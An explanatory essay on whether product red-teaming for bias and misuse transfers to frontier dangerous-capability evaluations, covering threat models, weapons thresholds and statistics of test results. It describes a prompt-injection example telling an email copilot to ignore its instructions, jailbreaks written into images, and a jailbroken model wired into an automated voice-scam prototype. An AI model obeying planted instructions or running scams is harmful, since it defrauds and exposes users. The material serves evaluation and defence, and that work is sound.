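# Does red-teaming AI products for bias and misuse carry over to evaluating dangerous capabilities?

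## Two kinds of testing and the question of transfer

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, or using it in ways that might cause problems, to find out how it fails before customers or criminals do. Large technology companies have teams that look for security holes, harmful content, bias and openings for misuse in their products. The laboratories that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, also run a second kind of test to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it could act on its own for long periods.

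Some companies now need both kinds of testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft (with its Frontier Governance Framework) and OpenAI among the developers that have published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Microsoft had been red-teaming AI products for years by then. How well that experience prepares a team to test for dangerous capabilities affects whom a company should hire and how much anyone should trust the results.

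### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency used red teams to work on the security of classified systems, and the wider cybersecurity industry took up the practice. In cybersecurity, the term has a fairly fixed meaning. A red team copies a real attacker's tactics and tries to get into a particular network or building, while a blue team defends it.

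The AI field borrowed the term "red-teaming" and uses it more broadly. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, trying, for example, to make a model answer a maths problem wrongly or reveal a (fake) credit card number. In a commentary on the event, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that some experts think this sort of prompting has more in common with stress-testing software than with a cyber red team's work.

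The term "red-teaming" still had no settled meaning in 2025. After a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, CSET reported that the field had no agreed best practices for it. Most participants thought red-teaming had to involve adversarial methods, but some disagreed. CSET found the boundary between red-teaming and capability elicitation, which tests what a system can do, "particularly unclear", and said that people often use the two terms interchangeably. It also reported that commercial developers may use red-teaming mostly to check product safety, while organisations concerned with national security use it to look for harm on the scale of a society.

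Proposals for reforming AI red-teaming differ. Majumdar and his co-authors complain that AI teams mostly look for flaws in finished models. They want red-teaming to return to critical thinking about a whole project, starting before anything is built. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose making AI red-teaming a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which found that the two communities work largely separately. No cyber paper described an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper reported a scanning or vulnerability-analysis stage. They reject the view that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own institutions.

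Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, acknowledge in a footnote that the definition of red-teaming is disputed. They adopt a broad one from the Frontier Model Forum, which covers harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Under that definition, a search for hate speech and a test of bioweapons knowledge are both red-teaming, so the shared name is not evidence that the same people can do both.

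### What a product red team looks for

Product red-teaming is adversarial or exploratory testing of an AI product or model, as people will use it, to find fixable failures. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice for generative AI, describes a mix of work that includes finding cyber vulnerabilities, auditing algorithms for discrimination and identifying harmful outputs.

Microsoft's AI Red Team is the best example of the mixture. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider account of its history. Microsoft officially established the team in 2018, and at first it concentrated on conventional security vulnerabilities and on inputs that fool older machine-learning models. Then models gained new abilities, began to handle images and sound, and got access to outside tools. Microsoft also began to ship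 far more AI products, including Bing Chat in February 2023. The team kept its security work and began testing for what the company calls responsible-AI harms, such as bias and harmful or illegal content.

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (assistants inside other software). About three quarters were thus applications built around a model, whereas the frontier laboratories mainly test the model itself.

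In one operation, for example, the team tested whether a text-to-image generator reproduced gender stereotypes. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, and left out everyone's gender so that the model had to choose. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The testers had in mind an average user asking for an ordinary picture, rather than an attacker.

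Other operations do need an attacker. Safeguards are the refusal training, content filters, monitoring and access limits that companies use to prevent misuse of a capable model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Microsoft's testers write some jailbreaks by hand and generate others with PyRIT, the team's open-source Python Risk Identification Tool, which automates sending, varying and scoring adversarial prompts. The red team reports the weaknesses it finds, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

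Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the experience. Testers should understand what a system can do and where people will apply it. Simple attacks often suffice, without computing gradients through the model. Red-teaming differs from running safety benchmarks. Automation helps to cover more of the risks, but human judgement remains crucial. Responsible-AI harms are pervasive but difficult to measure. Language models amplify old security risks and bring new ones, and the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

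### What a dangerous-capability evaluation looks for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, whether or not it is normally willing to. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made this distinction early, proposing separate evaluations for what a model can do and for its propensity to use a capability harmfully. The paper considered very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. The Microsoft testers made no such assumption and looked at what the image generator did for a normal customer.

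Many of these evaluations try to estimate uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small controlled study in which novices worked on tasks related to biological weapons, some with the company's newest model at the time and some with no model. Those who had the model did somewhat better, but even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Both findings depend on a comparison group and on someone able to recognise a fatal mistake in a plan, so an alarming transcript could not have supplied either one.

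Uplift also depends on things outside the model. CSET points out that uplift in a cyberattack varies with the attacker's existing expertise, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Testing the model alone provides no information about the network.

Evaluators want to learn what a model can do at its best, so they spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means bringing out that performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. They may also use a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained not to refuse, to measure ability without interference from safeguards.

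The laboratories test for dangerous capabilities in roughly three areas. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has remarked that every frontier laboratory's safety framework refers to biology, although general-purpose language models are not biology tools. The third area, autonomy, is the least clearly defined. It can mean running a long task without help, doing AI research or evading human control, and these need different tests. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

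OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names five criteria for putting a risk on such a list: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stereotyped pictures of secretaries do real damage, but they would hardly count as net new, and a developer can retrain the model to fix them. Much of what product red teams find would fail the same criteria.

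How laboratories respond to a result depends on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), there should be a reason to think that a model at the threshold makes the threat more likely, experts should be able to agree on whether a model has reached it, and developers should set the threshold while they design the test, before there is a result to argue about.

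OpenAI supplied a live case in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. In plain words, OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The verdict brought a requirement for stronger safeguards. The rules themselves were in motion by then: two weeks before the designation, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework that contains the threshold. (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models.)

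### What would have to carry over

Asking whether product experience transfers runs together three questions that may well have different answers.

A tester can usually recognise hate speech on reading it, but a practised jailbreaker may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a laboratory protocol would work. Microsoft's team has already had to call in specialists to assess content that neither its own staff nor an automated grader could evaluate.

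Methods such as prompt collections, automated attacks, scoring software and repeated sampling look easier to transfer because they aren't tied to a particular subject. But they may not measure the right thing when the question changes from whether a model will do something to whether it can.

A threat model states who causes a harm, by what steps, using what weakness, and with what result. Product teams have long practice in writing threat models about scammers and careless users. That practice is harder to carry over to autonomy, because there may be no human culprit. Sinha and colleagues observe that the software itself then becomes the adversary, unlike in the usual cybersecurity threat model, although they see a parallel in how security teams plan for a disloyal insider.

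People who do this work have taken two broad positions. Weidinger and colleagues, writing about Google's evaluation of its Gemini models, hold that testing for established harms such as bias and for emerging ones such as AI-assisted bioweapons is "largely a shared enterprise". They point to common methods, infrastructure and institutions, and warn against doing the two separately. In their account, both kinds of testing also suffer when test questions leak into training data and when developers tune their models to the tests they know about. Google DeepMind responded with "assurance" evaluations, which used prompts that the development team never saw. This arrangement would suit a bias test or a weapons test equally well.

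However, this is a company's description of its own practice, and it doesn't compare how the same testers performed on both kinds of harm. The content rules it lists for Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that generation, concern child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment. Google DeepMind also kept a separate council for extreme risks alongside its general safety review panel, so the sharing was only partial. Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Gemini account, describe their proposal as an extension of existing tests for bias and toxicity, but they also think that misuse and misalignment call for a new generation of evaluations.

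The other position treats testing for severe risks as a separate practice. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) contrasts this testing with the company's earlier red-teaming, which relied on crowdworkers. For threats to national security, Anthropic started by having specialists with decades of experience define which information is dangerous and how accurate it must be before it helps anyone. Harm often requires many correct pieces in combination, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic estimated that each domain would take 100 hours or more and spent over 150 on biology, using a secure interface without the monitoring on its public service. It also wanted the results strictly protected, since a good test of this kind produces information that nobody should publish.

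That secrecy makes the case harder to check, and the case rests on one company's project in one field. The practice is also less separate from other kinds of testing than its name suggests. Anthropic's biologists had to learn to jailbreak the model, which is a standard technique in product red-teaming, and one aim of the project was to turn their knowledge into automated tests that others could rerun.

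The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Weidinger and colleagues focus mostly on methods and institutions, and Anthropic on expertise, threat models and security, so a company could accept both accounts. They disagree about whether one evaluation programme should cover everything or whether severe risks need a separate group with its own specialists and security. By 2025, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products and run one experiment in automating a persuasive scam, but its open questions still included how to probe language models for dangerous capabilities such as persuasion, deception and replication.

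## Threat models: who is expected to do what harm

Microsoft's red team and the companies that write rules for frontier models both start from a threat model. The red team describes how a particular system can fail. A frontier developer also has to explain what currently stops people from causing the harm, because the aim is to find out whether a new model would change that.

### Microsoft's scheme for products

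Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a five-part scheme that the red team developed from its work on Microsoft's products. The System is whatever the team is testing, from a bare model to a finished application. The Actor is the person the testers imitate. Tactics, Techniques and Procedures, a phrase from conventional security, describe the attack in increasing detail. A tactic is a stage such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the list of steps needed to reproduce the attack. The Weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work. The Impact is the attack's result, such as stolen credentials or illegal content.

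Their example is an imaginary copilot that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the copilot to ignore its previous ones and show a malicious link. The System is the copilot and the Actor is the scammer. The technique is a cross-prompt injection attack, planting instructions in material that a model will read on somebody else's behalf. The Weakness is that language models often can't distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are working on. The Impact depends on the link, but a user who clicks on it might lose private data or install malware.

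In practice, one attack may combine several techniques and exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one fix. Where possible, the team matches its tactics and techniques to two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. A security engineer who has never tested a language model can therefore recognise much of a report.

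The Actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, as in the image-generator test. The same scheme therefore covers both data theft and a sexist picture. This substantially extends the conventional security model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with Impact, although it comes last in the scheme. Testers first pick a plausible real-world harm, then work backwards through the paths that could lead to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this approach is more likely to find something useful than starting from an attack strategy.

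The testers identify plausible impacts by considering where people will use the system and what it can do. A mistake by the same language model would do far more damage when summarising patients' medical records than when helping a novelist. A small model may not understand base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, in which case hiding a malicious instruction in base64 would waste the testers' time.

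The team extends this reasoning to weapons. Larger models generally know more about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so they could produce hazardous content, while a small model with rudimentary knowledge may not need the test. This is a sensible way to choose which models to test, but it doesn't establish how much a model must know to make a difference to someone trying to build a weapon.

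### How frontier developers model a risk

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security for use on severe AI risks. Analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as the use of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and look for ways a model could help cause it. They may also start with the model's abilities and project how someone could misuse them. The Forum thinks good threat modelling usually does both.

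Microsoft's red team does much the same when it starts from an impact and then considers what the system can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from the harm when it defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. Working back from impact therefore carries over almost unchanged to evaluating dangerous capabilities.

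The path to harm is much harder to check for a biological attack than for the email attack. Testers can run the email attack from beginning to end and see whether the link appears, but nobody can do that with a biological attack, so analysts fill in the steps from expert consultations, forecasting studies, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies.

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers five capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Microsoft develops a risk model for each, with advice from outside experts. These models rank specific scenarios and threat actors, the specific ways AI might raise or lower the risk, technical bottlenecks, and the severity and likelihood of the outcome. The highest-ranked scenarios guide red-teaming and evaluations.

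A scenario has to be narrow enough to test, and "AI helps terrorists" is too broad. The Forum's examples include a model that helps people with low or moderate skill develop a known chemical weapon, and one that helps highly skilled people develop a new biological weapon. A full scenario also lists the tasks involved, the model abilities the attacker would exploit, and the other tools the attacker would need.

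Such a scenario has to specify the actor's skill and budget as well as their role. "Scammer" is enough for the email copilot, because the attack either works or doesn't. But an explanation of laboratory technique might be decisive for a science graduate and useless to an experienced virologist. The choice of actor also affects how hard evaluators have to try, since Microsoft says the resources used to bring out a model's best performance should reflect those available to the actors in the threat model. Evaluators who underestimate the attacker will therefore make the test too weak. Product testers are used to naming an actor, but they would have to describe the actor much more exactly.

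Bottlenecks are the part of a threat model that product testers are least likely to have encountered. A bottleneck is whatever stops the actor today, such as a skill that takes years to learn. If people can already find instructions but can't carry them out, a model that repeats those instructions adds very little. Microsoft uses the bottlenecks in its risk models, along with general benchmarks, to rule out some scenarios early.

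The closest match to a bottleneck in the red team's scheme is the Weakness, but that term refers to a flaw in the product rather than a limit on the attacker. A model can remove a bottleneck while working as its designers intended, by teaching the attacker patiently and knowledgeably. A tester looking for flaws could miss this.

The risk model also needs a baseline for measuring uplift. Microsoft's baseline is the tools and information already available, including open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

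A risk model also needs estimates of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. For a sense of scale, the Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The likelihood estimates are the weakest part of the model. Nuclear engineers can often estimate likelihood from records of failed components, but AI developers have no comparable records, so most of their estimates are qualitative, and many of the numerical ones come from consulting experts.

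Product-style exploration can help at the start of this process. Microsoft lists open-ended red-teaming among the ways it looks for new capability risks, alongside research, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts. A red team can notice that a model does something unexpected, and others can then work out whether it matters on a national scale.

### Weapons thresholds at Microsoft and Anthropic

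Frontier developers turn their threat models into capability thresholds. When a model crosses one, the company generally adds safeguards and then tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure, and its advantage is that a company can decide what it will do before the dangerous model exists.

Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical before and after applying safeguards. It can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. A model rated high or critical needs further review and enough mitigation to lower its rating to medium or below. If Microsoft can't achieve that, it says it will pause development and deployment.

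| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't respond to questions about developing and delivering such weapons, or responds with information that is already public |
| Medium | Gives some help to an existing expert (PhD-level education in a related field) in developing a known threat |
| High | Gives an expert meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a novel threat, or gives a medium-skilled person (such as someone with a science or engineering education) meaningful uplift with a known one |
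| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person developing and delivering a known one |

The scale combines the attacker's skill with the novelty of the weapon. Giving an expert some help with a known weapon rates only medium, while giving a science graduate meaningful help with the same weapon rates high. This makes sense if the expert could have succeeded without help, and there are far more science graduates than specialists.

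However, Microsoft doesn't say where "some assistance" ends and "meaningful uplift" begins. The company says it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science is young, but two competent evaluators could look at the same results and one could rate the model medium and the other high. The lowest level also doesn't distinguish a model that has nothing useful to offer from one that doesn't answer.

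Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, which resembles part of Microsoft's high level, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

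The second threshold, for novel weapons, is much more specific. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Its bottleneck is the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team take a weapon from design to dissemination without recruiting one of those specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The model's effect is judged against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

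Anthropic reached this wording in stages. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates frontier models, quotes the policy as it stood in 2025. The upper threshold then concerned substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams. The uplift might come from novel weapon designs, faster existing processes or a dramatic reduction in technical barriers. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely.

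The current wording still leaves room for argument over whether a model replaces a specialist, but it gives evaluators a definite comparison between a team that has the model and a team that has recruited the specialist. Microsoft includes bottlenecks in its risk models but not in its thresholds, so someone who reads only the CBRN scale can't tell which obstacle the model has to remove.

Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. Microsoft compares against the tools available now. Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 for its novel-weapons threshold, and Google uses a world without generative AI. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by METR, uses the tools of 2021, though OpenAI has since begun to rewrite it. The same model could therefore offer a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over an open-weights model released last month.

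Fixed and moving baselines both have drawbacks. A fixed date gives a clear benchmark, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it ignores later changes in the world and could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds a little to what is already available and the total risk keeps growing, even though no single model exceeds the threshold. Product red teams rarely have to choose between the two, because a copilot that leaks a customer's email is defective even if every competitor's copilot does the same.

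### One scam under both schemes

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft red-team operation that falls close to the border between the two kinds of testing. The team investigated whether a scammer could use a state-of-the-art language model to automate voice scams. Their prompt jailbroke the model by stating that nobody would be harmed, and it also described persuasion tactics. The testers then connected the model to software that converted its output into natural-sounding speech with a controllable tone, and used speech recognition to transcribe the other person's replies for the model. The resulting system could attempt to scam someone in a spoken conversation.

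The case fits the red team's scheme easily. The System is the language model, the Actor is a scammer, the main technique is a jailbreak, and the Weakness is insufficient safety training. The Impact is that someone falls for the scam and loses money or has their identity stolen.

The testers built the system and got past the model's refusals, but the Impact is a prediction. They report no trial with people playing victims and no success rate. This may not matter much for Microsoft's purposes, because a model that agrees to run a scam needs better safety training whether it would fool one person in ten or one in a thousand.

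A frontier risk model could keep the scammer as its actor and still start from the victim's loss. The prototype provides some evidence about the actor's resources, because the team used readily available speech tools. But the case study doesn't compare the prototype with human scammers or recorded calls, identify what limits scammers now, or set a level of success at which the developer would have to act.

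*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a proper baseline, although for political persuasion and charity rather than fraud. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The software randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation with a chatbot about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

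The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters, and the better ones competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts below are in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
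| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The red team's prototype leaves open two questions that the researchers could address. They needed the control group to tell how much of a shift would have happened anyway. The human groups let them test whether AI adds anything to what a campaign can already get by hiring people, and not only whether AI can persuade.

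Hackenburg and colleagues also found that when they held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and true and false claims worked about equally well. In the terms of a frontier risk model, the humans' bottleneck was how fast they could produce arguments.

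The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

These results are no substitute for a test of the scam machine. An AI on a phone call can talk only at the speed of speech, so it would lose much of the advantage it had in text, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken persuasion to future work. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is also a much easier decision than transferring one's savings to a stranger. On the other hand, although the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, that would matter much less to a scammer than to an election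 campaign, because the victim needs to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

An AI may not need to be more persuasive than a human to help a scammer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that scams and influence campaigns have historically depended on a limited supply of human workers. If that supply is the main constraint, a machine no more convincing than an average caller could still do enormous damage by making thousands of calls at once. An experiment on uplift would then have to measure the cost of each successful fraud or the number of calls one criminal could run, which neither Microsoft's prototype nor the persuasion study did.

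Even with those numbers, an evaluator at Microsoft would have no threshold to compare them with. Microsoft added harmful manipulation to its framework in February 2026 but is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Its cyber scale includes social engineering at the medium level, but only where the model partly automates the planning and doesn't carry out the attack, whereas the scam prototype conducts the conversation itself.

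Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google may have convincing phone fraud in mind, but probably not changes in people's policy views or small gifts to charity. The threshold doesn't specify which contexts count or how large a change is substantial, so an evaluator would have to settle both before designing the experiment.

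## What each kind of result measures and can prove

After defining a threat model, testers must still choose which inputs to try and how to summarise the responses. These choices differ between tests for bias, misuse and dangerous capabilities, so the results measure different things even when they are all reported as percentages.

### Averages, worst cases and best performance

A bias test estimates an average. For example, the probability that an image generator draws a boss as a man varies with the prompt, and testers want to know the average probability across the prompts that ordinary customers type.

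In a misuse test, testers look for the prompt most likely to get forbidden content out of the model, among all the prompts an attacker could find. The average success rate across prompts matters much less, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it.

A capability evaluation looks for a maximum too, namely the best performance that elicitation can bring out of the model.

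In Microsoft's gender-bias test, the image generator could draw a different picture each time, so one picture of a male boss would have been little evidence of bias. The team therefore asked for 50 pictures per prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but give no counts. If 45 of the 50 had shown a male boss, the estimated rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. That would be ample evidence that the generator favours men for this prompt, but 50 pictures couldn't reliably distinguish it from a competitor that draws men 80% of the time.

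The interval also covers only one prompt. Microsoft's testers wrote prompts they thought might bring out bias, so even an average over all of them wouldn't match the average over the prompts customers use.

For misuse, suppose (again with invented numbers) that a team draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection of harmful requests, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate on that collection were 1%, the model would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% for prompts of that kind, but not for other kinds of prompts an attacker might try.

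Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but it often complied when they wrote the malicious instructions across an image. A sample of typed requests could have produced a respectable average for this model and missed the weakness.

The third invented example is a model that completes a difficult hacking task in 2% of attempts. Its average is poor, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would see no successes about 82% of the time, and might wrongly report that the model can't do the task.

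That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they aren't if the model fails every time because it lacks the same fact. It also matters whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can usually tell whether a program has broken into a machine, and can discard the failures. Someone with 98 faulty laboratory protocols and two sound ones may not know which to follow.

Even a good estimate of a model's best performance doesn't directly measure danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that evaluators need to ask both whether the model completes a task and how its performance changes a credible path to harm.

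Maximums are also hard to measure because testers see only the most extreme result among the things they tried. The true worst case or the model's best performance may go beyond anything they found. People who test for misuse already work with this uncertainty, so they may find capability evaluation more familiar than people who measure bias do.

A maximum means little unless the testers also state how much effort they put into finding it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a comparison of models called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's prompt injection figures measure how often attackers compromised a model within 15 attacks. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, the same model's rate for a single attack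 would be about 17%.

### One success and many failures

A single example can prove that some prompt gets past a model's safeguards, but testers would have to rule out every prompt to prove that none does. Similarly, one genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a hundred failures may only show that the evaluators used it badly.

Product red teams mostly work on the easier side of this asymmetry, since they are looking for failures to fix. In their position paper *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), all of Microsoft, point out that one verified failure can justify a fix even if nobody knows how often it happens. A frontier developer that wants to release a model often needs the opposite conclusion, that the model is below a threshold, and the evidence for that is usually a set of failed attempts.

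Even one success needs checking before it proves anything. Palia and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that announces it has issued a refund. Neither the announcement nor a record of the agent's request to the payment system proves that any money moved. Testers have to look at the account afterwards and check whether the agent had permission to make the refund.

Judging harmful text is less clear-cut. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight automated or rule-based methods of judging harmfulness to the same model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The study's human labels came from one person, so they aren't enough to determine which method was right. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how success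 was defined.

The consequences of a red-teaming success also depend on the claim being tested. Palia and colleagues say that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access. That is a reasonable precaution, and such a case would prove that the safeguards can fail. It wouldn't by itself prove the "meaningful uplift" that Microsoft's high threshold requires.

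The same distinction explains why Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming and safety benchmarking are different activities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which makes models easy to compare, but its designers had to know what harm they were looking for. Microsoft's red team looks for harms that nobody has defined yet and failures specific to one application, while partner teams at the company run standard benchmarks such as Toxigen and DecodingTrust. A problem that red-teamers discover can become the subject of a new benchmark.

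A red team's findings don't work as a benchmark. Testers choose prompts they expect to cause failures, so the share that succeeds partly reflects how good the testers are. A collection of jailbreaks also lacks all three things that Palia and colleagues say a team needs to estimate how often customers will meet a failure: a defined population of uses, a defensible way of sampling from it, and an account of how often people will be exposed to the problem.

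### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result can still be evidence, even though it isn't proof. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs and compares two hypotheses about a model: that it produces harmful output at some worrying rate *p*, or at an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is less than one. In most of the examples *r* is a half. If a model produces no harmful output in *n* independent trials, the likelihood ratio is

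[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The likelihood ratio for a clean run is the probability of that run if the worrying hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the acceptable one is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near one barely changes the odds, while a ratio near zero is strong evidence against the worrying hypothesis.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean run gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, so the odds of the worrying hypothesis fall about fourteenfold. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about a quarter. A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a dangerous model would probably produce one.

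Kaur's two theorems follow from this. Suppose that a clean run has to multiply the odds by some factor *τ* or less, and that nobody can run more than *N* independent trials. A test within that limit can be large enough if the harm rate is above roughly −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)], but not if the rate is below that, however varied the prompts. If the limit is 100,000 prompts and a clean run only has to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful outputs in 100,000.

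The number of clean trials that a test needs rises quickly as the worrying rate falls:

| Effect on the odds of the worrying rate | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the evidence in the bottom row. Collecting that much evidence is practical for a common harm such as abusive language, but for a harm that appears once in 10,000 responses, it would take more than 90,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100.

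Comparing models takes more prompts than many benchmark tables suggest. Kaur estimates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers using AdvBench would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

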